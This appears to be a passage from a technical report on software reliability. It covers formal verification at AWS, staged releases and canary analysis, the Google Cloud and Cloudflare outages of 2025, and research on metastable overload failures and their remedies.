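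Amazon's engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how one of them used it to check the replication design of DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012. The engineer, who had designed the replication himself, had already tested it on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, stress-tested it for long periods on real hardware, and written detailed informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and described the design in it in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines, the TLA+ model checker, TLC, found a bug that could lose data and that design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. The shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps.

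Another engineer used TLA+ on an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found it in seconds. He then added the fix his team had already designed and reviewed to the description, and TLC showed that the bug could still occur by a different route. By the time of the article, seven Amazon teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and engineers typically got useful results after two or three weeks of learning. Enthusiasts chose to report these successes, but in the DynamoDB case conventional methods had a fair chance to find the bug first.

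TLC, the model checker for TLA+, covers only a finite case, such as three machines and a few requests, so its result is not a general proof. Engineers rely on design mistakes usually showing up in small cases. TLC also checks a description of the design rather than the code. Engineers who heard about TLA+ most often asked how they could know that the code matched the verified design, and Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know". They argued that correct code is unlikely to come from a broken design, and that writing down the invariants helps programmers add better checks to the code.

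AWS has since narrowed this gap. Many of its engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, so the company adopted another language, P. In P, engineers describe a system as a set of programs that change state and send each other messages, which is similar to how they already build services. The team behind S3, the AWS storage service, used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest write, and found several design bugs early. In 2023 AWS built PObserve, which checks whether the logs of a running system match its P description. This finds mismatches between the code and the design, but only in behaviour that occurred and was logged.

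Some components are worth the effort of a full mathematical proof, which covers all inputs. Brooker and Desai give the example of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its developers wrote an implementation in Dafny, a language built for proofs, and proved several security properties. Customers use a faster version written in Rust, so the developers test it by comparing its answers with the Dafny version's.

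### Project C2

Few engineers have the skill to write formal descriptions, and Brooker and Desai predicted in 2025 that language models would soon help. On 30 November 2026 AWS announced Project C2, which combines language models with formal descriptions. At the company's conference, Brooker explained how it works, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2*. A developer supplies a link to the code and a short description of the bugs to look for. An agent writes a formal description of what the code should do, then tries to check the code against it using automated reasoning, software that applies mathematical logic. If the check points to a bug, the agent writes a test that demonstrates it and proposes a fix.

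Brooker's announcement gives a total of over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source databases and storage systems, while MarketBeat quotes him as saying "nearly 800" reproducible bugs. Some of them could lose or corrupt data. AWS also uses the method on its own services, including DynamoDB, and has opened it to a limited number of customers.

All of these figures, and the claim that C2 finds bugs the most advanced models miss, come from AWS, which is selling the tool. The tests make the bug count more credible than a list of suspected bugs would be. But the agent also wrote the description of correct behaviour, so a test may show only that the code departs from that description, which could be wrong. The maintainers of the 22 projects are the best judges of whether the bugs are real, so the number they accept will be better evidence than the number AWS reports. Trail of Bits, a security company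 with its own AI bug-finding effort, publishes this kind of breakdown. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of the 2,036 potential bugs it has reported, or 23%, though more fixes may follow.

### Faults outside the model

A simulator or a model checker can find a fault only if its model allows the fault to happen and somebody has written an invariant that the fault breaks. TigerBeetle's invariant was too weak to catch the stuck replica, and Wayne's first description of the counter left out the event that mattered. FoundationDB's developers believed that the operating system guaranteed more than it did and built that assumption into their simulator, so it missed several bugs.

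Zhou and colleagues also could not test libraries or services written outside Flow in simulation, so they mostly avoided depending on them. They replaced ZooKeeper, a coordination service, with their own code after tests with real faults found two bugs in it. A database team can do this, but a team at Meta whose service depends on dozens of others cannot rewrite them all. It has to simulate them with simple stand-ins that behave as the team expects the real services to. The Logstash failure, in which a stalled log program made engineers' commands hang, came from a connection that the responders did not know existed, so they would probably not have included it in a simulator.

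Faults that depend on load are harder still. In the loop above, the simulated clock doesn't advance while the code runs, so a server can handle a million requests in zero simulated time and never falls behind. To study overload, engineers have to assign each piece of work a duration based on measurements from real machines. Suppose they measured 1,000 requests a second on the old hardware. A simulated server that receives 900 a second keeps up. If the new hardware handles only 700 under full load, the real queue grows by 200 requests every second, and after ten seconds a new request waits nearly three seconds. Clients with a two-second timeout then give up and retry, and the overload can become metastable.

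In 2015, Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to predict such slowdowns. Ten years later, Brooker and Desai reported that AWS was increasingly using simulations with realistic timings to predict them, though the tools were at an early stage and the modelling was expensive. Datadog's *How We Use Formal Modeling, Lightweight Simulations, and Chaos Testing* describes using a model checker for correctness and a simplified simulation to estimate latency and cost. FoundationDB's team runs separate performance tests on real clusters every night. Even these tests use workloads that engineers chose in advance, so operators also limit how many users a new version can reach until it has handled some real traffic.

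## Releasing changes in stages

Operators release a change to a few machines first, and to more only after it has worked there, which limits the harm a bad change can do. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook for site reliability engineers, even a fully automated pipeline will miss some defects that appear only under real traffic.

### From build to full release

Suppose a service runs on 10,000 instances and handles a million requests a second. A staged release of a new version would go roughly like this:

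1. A build system turns the code into a package and runs the automated tests. Every later stage uses this same package.
2. A rollout tool installs the package on ten instances, called the canary after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. The canary receives 1,000 requests a second, or 0.1% of the traffic.
3. For ten minutes, monitoring software compares the canary with a control group of ten instances that still run the old version.
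4. If the canary is no worse, the tool installs the package on perhaps 1% of instances and waits some hours, because faults such as memory leaks take time to appear.
5. The tool continues in larger waves, one region or group of regions at a time, and repeats the comparison after each.
6. If a comparison fails, the tool stops and reinstalls the old package, which engineers call a rollback, without waiting for a person.

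A version that fails every request throughout the ten-minute canary does as much damage as a complete outage of 0.6 seconds. With a 99.95% target, the team could make this mistake more than 2,000 times a month and stay within its error budget. The same version running on all 10,000 instances would use nearly half the monthly budget in ten minutes.

A rollback does not work if the new version has already changed something the old one depends on. For example, it may have stored records in a format that the old version cannot read. Teams avoid this by first releasing a version that can read both formats. Once that version is running everywhere, they release one that writes the new format.

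Operators usually order the waves so that the first ones affect the fewest or least critical users. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, tries new software on its own employees' traffic, then on free customers and then on increasing percentages of all customers (Cloudflare, *Code Orange*, 2025). Microsoft's Azure moves changes through a staging environment, a canary, a pilot, a lightly used region, a busier region, half of the paired regions and finally the other half (Li, Cheng and colleagues, *Gandalf*, 2020). More than 20% of Azure's rollouts took over 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The first users often differ from the rest, so a fault in a feature that only paying customers use can go unnoticed in the early waves.

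### Comparing a canary with a control group

At Google, many rollout tools use one shared program to compare canary and control instances. Davidovič and Beyer (2018) report in *Canary Analysis Service* that the program judged hundreds of thousands of changes a day, including new programs, configuration and data sets. The rollout tool sends it the names of the instances, and it collects measurements from both groups, runs checks and returns PASS or FAIL. Typical checks are whether the canary crashes more often than the control group, returns more errors or loads a data set of a different size. If any check fails, the whole release fails. The program needs at least five minutes of data.

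Operators compare the canary with a control group running the old version because error rates change for many reasons. If a network fault doubles errors across a whole region during a release, both groups get worse, and the new version correctly passes. But the comparison tests only whether the canary is worse than the old version, so a canary that is just as broken as the old version also passes.

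Running many checks on many releases produces frequent false alarms. If a release has to pass 20 independent checks and each has a 5% chance of failing a healthy version, 64% of healthy releases will fail at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Google's service reduces false alarms by learning how each check has turned out in similar releases and ignoring failures it would have predicted. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually accepts the fault as normal.

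*Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes an open-source tool that Google and Netflix developed from Netflix's internal canary system. According to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is one user's estimate in a post promoting the tool, but it is plausible. It also implies that the other three-quarters would still happen.

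### What a canary can detect

The number of requests a canary handles largely determines what it can detect. The canary in the example handles 600,000 in ten minutes. If the old version fails 0.1% of requests, the control group records about 600 errors, give or take 25 by chance (the square root of 600). A new version that doubles the error rate produces about 1,200. Two healthy groups would typically differ by about 35 errors, so a gap of 600 is easy to detect.

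Smaller faults are harder to separate from chance. A version that fails 0.11% of requests produces about 660 errors, about 60 more than its control, and a healthy canary would have a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. If the canary ran for 100 minutes, the gap would grow to 600 errors, while the typical chance difference would grow only to about 110.

Rare faults may not occur in the canary. A fault that affects one request in a million appears 0.6 times on average in 600,000 requests, so there is a 55% chance (e^−0.6) that it does not appear. If it appears once, nobody will notice one extra error among 600 unless it is of an unusual kind, such as a crash. On the full fleet, the same fault causes one request to fail every second. The canary would have to run for 50 minutes to have a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once.

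Some faults appear only when much of the fleet runs the new version, so a canary will never reveal them however long it runs. Suppose a shared database can serve 1.5 million reads a second and the old version uses a million. The new version reads the database twice for each request instead of once. The canary adds 1,000 reads a second, too few to notice, and the database reaches its limit only when half the fleet has the new version. By then it is slow for old and new instances alike, so the comparison with the control group shows no difference. Google's service can partly deal with this by comparing a back end that serves only the canary with one that serves the old version, but a single shared database cannot be divided that way.

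### Gandalf

A canary comparison is also difficult when many releases overlap. When Li and colleagues were writing, Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters, which are groups of servers, received more than one in a day. If servers in a cluster start crashing, any of these releases may be responsible, or none. Li and colleagues describe container faults that occurred on more than 200 clusters during a host operating system update. Defective firmware had caused the faults, which began before the update.

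Microsoft built Gandalf to watch all of Azure's rollouts at once. Microsoft describes it as a global watchdog that works alongside tests, release rules and the local watchdogs of individual components. Gandalf first looks for unusual numbers of faults in logs and performance data. It then ranks the current rollouts by how closely each matches the faults in time and place. A classifier decides whether the damage is serious enough to stop the top-ranked rollout. If so, the deployment software halts it, and the team responsible gets a ticket with the evidence.

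The system runs a fast and a slow version of this analysis. The fast version covers the hour before and the hour after a component reaches each machine, when most catastrophic faults appear. The slow version covers 30 days. In one case, faults emerged gradually, starting more than 32 hours after a release. Li and colleagues say that such faults are usually triggered by a particular customer action, such as opening a certain directory. Even 30 days can be too short, since a defect in Microsoft 365 surfaced three months after it had passed a staged release.

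Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early in rollouts of Azure's data-plane software, which runs on the machines that host customers' virtual servers. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4%, so about one in 13 stopped a release that was not at fault. Li and colleagues give its recall, the share of bad releases it caught, as 100%, by which they mean that no bad release caused a high-impact outage.

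The control-plane results are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8%, with two false alarms and two missed faults in more than 1,200 regional deployments. Two false alarms at that precision imply about 39 alarms, 37 of them correct. With two faults missed, recall by the usual definition would be about 95%, which would still be a good result. The published figure would fit if they had divided the two misses by all 1,200 deployments, including those without faults.

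### Feature flags and configuration

A staged release controls which machines have the new code. A feature flag controls who uses it. Engineers wrap the new code in a condition, install it everywhere with the flag off, and then turn the flag on for a growing share of users:

```
if flag_on("new_search", user):
    run the new code
else:
    run the old code
```

To turn a flag on for 5% of users, the program usually uses each user's identifier to calculate a number from 0 to 99 and runs the new code if the number is below 5. Those users therefore stay in the group when the share rises to 20%. If something goes wrong, engineers can turn the flag off in seconds, whereas reinstalling the old version may take hours.

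Flags bring their own risks. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and no team tests them all. Google Cloud (2025) reported that a configuration change on 19 May 2025 switched a flag off by mistake, and customers had trouble creating virtual servers in two regions and shutting down one cheap type of server worldwide for 8 hours and 42 minutes. Companies that get their flags from an outside service also depend on that service. Harness, which sells software-release tools, reported that its flag service recovered late from Google's June 2025 outage because customers' programs overwhelmed it with retries.

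A flag's value is one kind of configuration, the settings and data that a running program reads from outside its code. Limits, security rules and lists of addresses are other kinds. Operators release configuration separately from code. An engineer or a program changes a value in a central store, the store copies it to every machine, and the running programs pick it up without restarting. Cloudflare's system, Quicksilver, copies changes to 90% of the company's servers within seconds.

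This speed is very useful in an emergency, but a new setting can change a program's behaviour as much as new code can, and can make it run code that has been installed for weeks but never used. Staging every setting is a lot of work at this scale. If each of Meta's 100,000 daily configuration changes had its own ten-minute canary, about 700 canaries would be running at any moment.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

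Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 involved code that had already passed a staged release. Service Control, the program that crashed on a policy record with blank fields, checks that each request to Google's cloud is authorized and within its quota. In its incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google says it added a new quota check to Service Control on 29 May and released it region by region. Nothing went wrong during the release because the faulty code ran only when a policy called for it, and no policy yet did, so a canary of any size or length would have missed the fault.

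Two weeks later the record reached every region at once, and all of them had the faulty code. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had built a "red button" that could turn off this part of the program, and they finished applying it everywhere about 40 minutes after the outage began. In the larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they read from, and recovery took longest in us-central1, at about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some products took longer, and the last one recovered at 18:18 Pacific time, about seven and a half hours after the outage started, according to the status updates in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

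Google wrote that the change lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, and that with a flag "the issue would have been caught in staging". That is true only if someone had tried a policy with blank fields while the flag was on for a few internal projects. If engineers had seen no trouble for two weeks and turned the flag on everywhere, the faulty record would still have crashed every region.

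Copying the record gradually would have helped in either case, since the first region to receive it would have crashed while the others kept working. Google has promised to do this for all globally copied data, even when the business wants it in every region almost at once. It has also promised to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and to make Service Control "fail open", so that it keeps serving requests when one of its checks breaks. Failing open is sensible for quotas, where at worst some customers exceed their limits for a while, but it would be dangerous for authorization, because a broken check would give access to unauthorized users.

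### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

About 20% of websites use Cloudflare, according to a W3Techs figure cited in Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). Its servers in hundreds of cities handle visitors' requests before they reach a customer's machines, so its failures take many unrelated sites down at once.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model relies on a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request that it examines. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC engineers began to change permissions on the database so that users could see the details of some underlying tables. The query had never specified which database to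 use, because only one had been visible until then. It now also returned entries from the underlying tables, which added duplicates to the file.

The program that reads the file on each server sets aside memory for at most 200 features, and it normally used about 60. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only 120, so the number of features must have more than doubled. When the file exceeded the limit, the code did not handle the error, the program crashed, and visitors received error pages. Some customers were still on an older version of the program, which did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, as if it came from a bot. Those who blocked bots turned away real visitors.

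Engineers were changing the database permissions gradually, a few machines at a time, but each new file went to the whole network at once. A query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part of the database and a good file otherwise, so for a while the network failed and recovered every few minutes. This looked like an attack to the engineers, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and sent out an older good one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare's accounts differ on how long the disruption lasted. It was about three hours by the times in the post-mortem, and two hours and ten minutes according to the company's later plan.

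The second outage began at 08:47 UTC on 5 December. About two days earlier, the developers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, had disclosed a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. The React team rated its severity 10.0, the maximum, TechInformed reports. To detect attacks, Cloudflare was gradually raising the limit on how much of each request it inspected, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which cannot release changes gradually.

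Cloudflare (2025) reports that it followed the standard procedure and used a "killswitch", a control for quickly disabling a security rule that misbehaves. But nobody had ever used it on a rule of this type, which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read the result the rule would have produced and failed because there was none. The bug had existed for years. It affected customers who used both the older version of the software and a particular set of security rules. These customers accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

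The change reached the whole network by 08:48, and automatic alerts led engineers to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed it at 09:11, and service was back a minute later. Good monitoring could not have limited the damage, because the change was everywhere two minutes before anyone knew of a problem. Releasing a change in stages protects users only if each stage lasts longer than it takes to detect a problem. In July 2024 the security vendor CrowdStrike similarly crashed Windows computers around the world with a data file it sent to all its customers at once.

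### Code Orange

After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to fix how it released configuration, but it had not finished by 5 December. Two weeks later it announced "Code Orange: Fail Small", a plan that took priority over all other work. Cloudflare already released software in stages, with each team stating how to recognize a failed release, how fast to proceed and what to do if something breaks. It aimed to do the same for configuration by the end of March 2026. The plan also covered how each program behaves when another one fails, and how engineers access their tools in an emergency.

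Cloudflare declared the project complete on 1 May 2026 (*Code Orange*, 2026). A new component called Snapstone packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the results and reverses it if they are bad. Programs that receive data they cannot read now keep using the last good version ("fail stale"). If they have none, they either let traffic through or block it, as the team decided in advance. Some services also run as separate copies for different groups of customers. The copy of the Workers platform that serves free customers gets new versions first, and the platform had more than 50 releases in one week in April.

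Difficulty getting emergency access had slowed the response to both outages, because Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products and some of those products had failed. The company set up backup ways into 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them on 7 April. It also turned its lessons into mandatory coding rules, and AI reviewers check every change against them. One rule forbids the Rust command that turned an unhandled error into a crash in November.

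This account comes from Cloudflare, which claims only that configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases". Teams decide what to put into Snapstone, which does not find dangerous settings by itself. The November fault was in a data file that a query wrote automatically, and someone could easily have left that file off a list of configuration. Cloudflare says that on 22 January, while the project was under way, an automated routing policy error caused a router in Miami to announce some internet routes that it should not have. Even so, the November file would very probably fail at an early stage now, because it immediately crashed the programs that read it.

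### Urgent security updates

Cloudflare explained in its November post-mortem that the bot file has to go out often and fast because "bad actors change their tactics quickly". While a new defence is in a canary, most customers do not have it. In its December plan, however, the company concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

How often operators release changes instantly matters as much as how urgent each change is. If one instant change in 1,000 took the network down for 25 minutes, each change would cause an average of 1.5 seconds of outage. Delaying a defence against an active attack by an hour to avoid that would probably be a mistake. But Cloudflare produced a new bot file every five minutes, or 288 a day. At the same failure rate, that file alone would cause an outage about every three and a half days. The true rate was evidently much lower,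 but the comparison suggests keeping instant release for rare emergencies and staging all routine changes.

In December, Cloudflare released the urgent change in stages. Turning off the testing tool could have waited, but that change went out instantly because the tool's switch was in the global system. The outage is therefore weak evidence that security work requires instant changes, although Cloudflare presents it in its plan as a case of having to get ahead of attackers.

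Operators can also shorten the stages. In early 2018 Microsoft quickly updated the operating system on millions of Azure machines to protect customers from Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processors. Most catastrophic faults at Azure appeared within an hour of a release, so running an urgent update at a small scale for an hour first would avoid most of the worst outcomes. Bot files would need much shorter stages because a new one is ready every five minutes, but the old file keeps working during the rollout and is only slightly out of date.

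Operators can also make the patch less urgent. Cloudflare has since argued that the architecture around a vulnerability matters more than the speed of the patch. If a second layer of defence can hold attackers off for a few hours, engineers can use that time to release the fix in stages.

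## Metastable failures, in which overload sustains itself

Engineers usually end an outage by undoing its trigger, for example by rolling back a bad release. That is not enough in a metastable failure, because the overload sustains itself after the trigger is gone. Operators have long known some cases by names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral". *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) brought them into one framework, using examples from years of running large systems. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated how new the idea was, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

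### Stable, vulnerable and stuck

The framework has three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the system handles its load well, but a large enough shock, called the trigger, can start a feedback loop. In the metastable failure state, that loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone, and goodput, the rate at which the system does useful work, stays very low.

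Bronson and colleagues' paper gives a retry loop as one example. Suppose a database can answer 300 queries a second, and the web servers that call it retry each failed query once. At 280 queries a second the database is healthy. Then a network fault stalls it for ten seconds. The queries time out, the web servers send each one again, and demand doubles to 560 a second. When the network recovers, the database can answer only 300 of the 560 queries arriving each second, so a queue forms, and soon every query waits longer than the timeout. The database still answers 300 queries a second, but its answers arrive after the web servers have timed out. The web servers count those queries as failures and retry them, so demand stays at 560.

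The database recovers only if new queries drop below 150 a second. At that rate, it receives fewer than 300 queries a second even if the web servers send every query twice, so it can empty its queue. This database is therefore stable below 150 queries a second and vulnerable between 150 and 300. An engineer who looks at it after the network fault sees 280 new queries a second, a load it handled easily a few minutes earlier.

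Operators run systems in the vulnerable state because the stable state wastes capacity. To make 280 queries a second safe, the operator in this example would need a database almost twice as large. With a cache, the extra capacity needed is even greater. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that handles 300 requests a second behind a cache that answers 90% of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 reach the database, most of them time out, and the application can't refill the cache. To survive this without any other protection, the operator would need a database ten times as large, and the cache would no longer save any database capacity.

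In his talk *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024), who co-wrote both papers, calls it naïve to try to avoid the vulnerable state and says that avoiding it is sometimes impossible. He recommends understanding the system's workloads and algorithms, designing it to resist triggers and protecting its most vulnerable components.

Huang and colleagues express the boundary of the stable state as a formula. Let C be the load a healthy system can handle, w₁ the largest factor by which the loop can multiply the load, and w₂ the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. The system always recovers once the trigger has gone if its normal load is below

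C / (w₁ × w₂)

In the database example, w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1, so the limit is 150 queries a second. If the web servers retried twice, the limit would be 100, and if the long queue also halved the database's speed, it would be 50. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. The formula assumes the worst case, so a system above the limit may still recover, depending on how far the loop has gone when the trigger ends. At 280 queries a second, the database has room for about 7% more, so it recovers if the loop has added less than that.

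Huang and colleagues tested how sharp the boundary is with a MongoDB database that kept copies on three servers. A client retried each operation up to four times after waiting three seconds. The researchers then briefly cut the processor time available to the main server:

| Normal load per second | Processor time removed | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | recovered |
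| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | stuck |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | recovered |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | recovered |

In the stuck run, the client attempted about 20,000 operations a second and only about 600 succeeded. Making the trigger one second longer, or two percentage points larger, turned a brief slowdown into an outage. A team that sees its system recover from a trigger of one size has therefore learned little about whether it would recover from a slightly larger one.

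### Public outages

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for real cases (over 600, according to the slides for the paper; Huang, 2022). They looked for temporary triggers, work that multiplied afterward, and repairs typical of these failures, such as heavy load shedding. They found 21 cases, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and added one from inside Twitter, where some of them worked. By their count, at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. AWS had another such collapse in October 2025, in the system that manages leases on the servers behind EC2, its virtual-server service.

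About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configuration, or unnoticed bugs. Load spikes played a part in about 35% of the incidents, and 45% had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours. Huang and colleagues give the full range as 1.5 to 73.5 hours, but their list includes outages of about ten minutes and 69 minutes.

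These numbers describe a small, selected group. Companies are more likely to publish a detailed report about a long outage. Many reports left out details, so Huang and colleagues had to use judgement and marked some cases as only plausible. Metastable failures were rare, making up about one in 30 of the reports they searched, but unusually severe.

In the Twitter case, the loop reduced capacity instead of adding load. During a test at peak load, a long queue built up in a core service. The queued requests took up memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory it no longer needs. That left less processor time for requests, and the queue grew further. Operators began turning traffic away 35 minutes after the peak. Load later fell to more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but the queue was still more than 50% longer than it had been then. The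 service recovered only when they restarted it. Twitter's engineers had seen similar incidents many times and had blamed slow back-end services, memory settings and a shortage of processors. Fixing those problems made the service less vulnerable but did not remove the loop.

### Predicting when a system will tip

Researchers have since tried to find these failures before they happen. Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, use a very small model in which units of work move between queues in rounds. In their retry example, a server handles three requests a round and at most ten can wait. When more than four are waiting, the clients send up to three retries a round:

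```
waiting(t) = min(10, new(t-1) + max(waiting(t-1) - 3, 0) + retries(t-1))
retries(t) = min(3, max(waiting(t-1) - 4, 0))
```

Suppose that a burst of requests arrives and that no new request ever follows it. The equations then give these values:

| Round | Burst of 9: waiting | Burst of 9: retries | Burst of 10: waiting | Burst of 10: retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
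| 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The server clears a burst of nine requests in six rounds. After a burst of ten, the queue stays at seven forever, because in each round the server handles three requests and the clients send three more copies of earlier ones. The server keeps working at full speed even though no new requests are arriving.

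Farahbakhsh and colleagues also prove that a system in their model can have a metastable state only if it contains a feedback cycle, in which a quantity depends on its own earlier value. Without a cycle, each input affects the output for a limited number of rounds, so the effects of a burst must eventually end. A cycle alone does not make a system metastable. For example, the length of an ordinary queue depends on its earlier length, but the queue still empties. Searching for cycles therefore gives engineers only a list of possible causes, which would be long in a system with hundreds of thousands of connections between services.

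In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues from AWS and academic institutions use more realistic models of services. They describe a service once, by its queues, threads, timeouts and retries, and study it with a series of tools. A mathematical queueing model takes seconds, and a simulation that follows individual requests takes minutes. An emulator, which runs on the real cloud infrastructure but sleeps for a suitable time instead of doing any work, takes hours. Finally, engineers run a stress test on the real service. The faster tools narrow thousands of configurations down to a few worth testing with the slower ones, which show where the faster ones are inaccurate.

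In one simulation, a server that could handle 10 requests a second normally received five. Clients waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. Traffic then surged to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. With room for 150 requests in the queue, the server was still overloaded half an hour after the surge ended, but with room for 35 it recovered. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as a client waits, so the server kept answering requests that clients had abandoned. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so every request the server accepted got an answer in time.

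The emulator also got stuck with the longer queue, but after the surge the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulator, and the team did not yet know why. Isaacs and colleagues say that service operators find only the stress test on the real system convincing. The team has simulated up to three services that depend on each other, far fewer than the 13 in a median notification trace at Meta.

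*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), by the same six researchers, uses a Markov chain, a model that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each state consists of the number of requests in the system and the number that clients are waiting to retry. The server in the paper's example handles 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5, and clients give up after nine seconds and retry up to three times. Without retries, a queue of 100 would shrink by half a request a second and empty in a little over three minutes. In a simulation with retries, a surge filled the queue to about 100, and the queue had not emptied ten minutes after the surge ended.

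Alvaro and colleagues call a system metastable if it has two or more groups of states, such as one with a short queue and one with a full queue, that it enters quickly and leaves very rarely. They formalize this with escape probabilities, which are roughly the chances that the system leaves one group for another. By this definition a stuck system eventually recovers by chance, so what matters in practice is how long that takes. In the queue example, the expected recovery time rises sharply once the queue has room for more than about 75 requests.

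The model also predicts that the queue will drain quickly if operators cut arrivals from 9.5 to 8 requests a second, and a simulation confirmed this. The worst-case formula guarantees recovery only below 2.5 a second (10 ÷ 4, since each request can cause four attempts). An operator who trusts the more detailed model can therefore refuse about 16% of requests instead of about 74%. But the model becomes less accurate as retries multiply, so the researchers have to calibrate it against simulations first.

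### Whether overload defines the class

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of this work describes a symptom, overload, and leaves out the cause, which is the way parts are combined. The paper calls a part stabilising if it returns to a good state whenever its surroundings behave well. A server is stabilising because it empties its queue when it receives fewer requests than it can handle. Its clients are stabilising too, because their list of unanswered requests shrinks when answers arrive faster than new requests.

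After a shock, clients and a server can each harm the other while trying to recover. The clients send retries, which lengthen the server's queue. The server then spends its time answering copies of requests it has already answered, so the clients' list of pending requests does not shrink. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such a cycle a metastable fault and prove that, under their assumptions, every metastable failure requires one. Whether a fault leads to a failure depends on the order in which the system does its work.

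If the cause is a cycle, engineers can sometimes break it without refusing any requests. For instance, the server can keep new requests and retries in separate queues and serve the new ones first. Clients then receive useful answers again, and the retries die out. Clients can also wait longer before each further retry (exponential backoff), but this delays some answers.

The definition also covers failures without overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, where the number of active servers kept oscillating. Bronson and colleagues' definition, which requires lasting overload, would exclude it. The broader definition seems right here, because a loop between working parts kept the system in a bad state, just as in a retry storm. It is unclear how common such cases are. Farahbakhsh and colleagues say they have seen several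 but describe only this one in detail, and Huang and colleagues could not have found many because they were looking for signs of overload. The overload definition is easier to use during an outage, though, because engineers can measure load and capacity but may not know which parts form the cycle. So far, Farahbakhsh and colleagues have applied their method to models of these systems, not to production code.

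### Remedies that can join the loop

Operators have several standard defences against overload, and each of them can strengthen a loop if engineers set it up badly.

Load shedding means refusing some requests on purpose so that the rest succeed. More than half of the recoveries that Huang and colleagues studied involved it. In the database example, operators would have to refuse almost half of the 280 new queries a second to get below 150, and the web servers must not retry the refused ones. Refusing a query also takes work. If it takes a tenth as much work as answering one, the database can still answer 271 queries a second when 560 arrive. When 3,000 arrive, it spends all its time refusing them. Web servers that immediately retry every refused query raise the load toward that level.

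A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of normal traffic, however many requests fail. With a budget of 10%, retries can multiply the load by at most 1.1, and the database's safe limit rises from 150 queries a second to 273. That is still too low for a load of 280, but a budget of 5% would raise it to 286. Every layer needs a budget, because if three services in a chain each try a failing call three times, one click can cause 27 attempts at the last call. A budget also does not limit reloads by users who see an error, because each reload looks like a new request.

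Some programs have a circuit breaker that stops them from calling a service when too many calls fail. After a pause, the breaker lets a few test calls through, and if they succeed, normal traffic resumes. The pause gives the service time to clear its queue. But if the breakers in thousands of callers open together, they may also close together, and the returning traffic can overload the service again. Engineers avoid this by adding random delays and restoring traffic gradually. While the breaker is open, callers may switch to another copy of the service, which then has to handle both loads.

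Limits on queue length work well in the example from Isaacs and colleagues, but the right limit depends on the server's speed. If a slow disk halved that speed to five requests a second, the queue of 35 would take seven seconds to clear, and clients would again give up before their answers arrived. It is safer to drop any request that has waited longer than its client will wait. Refused clients may still retry, so a queue limit works best with a retry budget.

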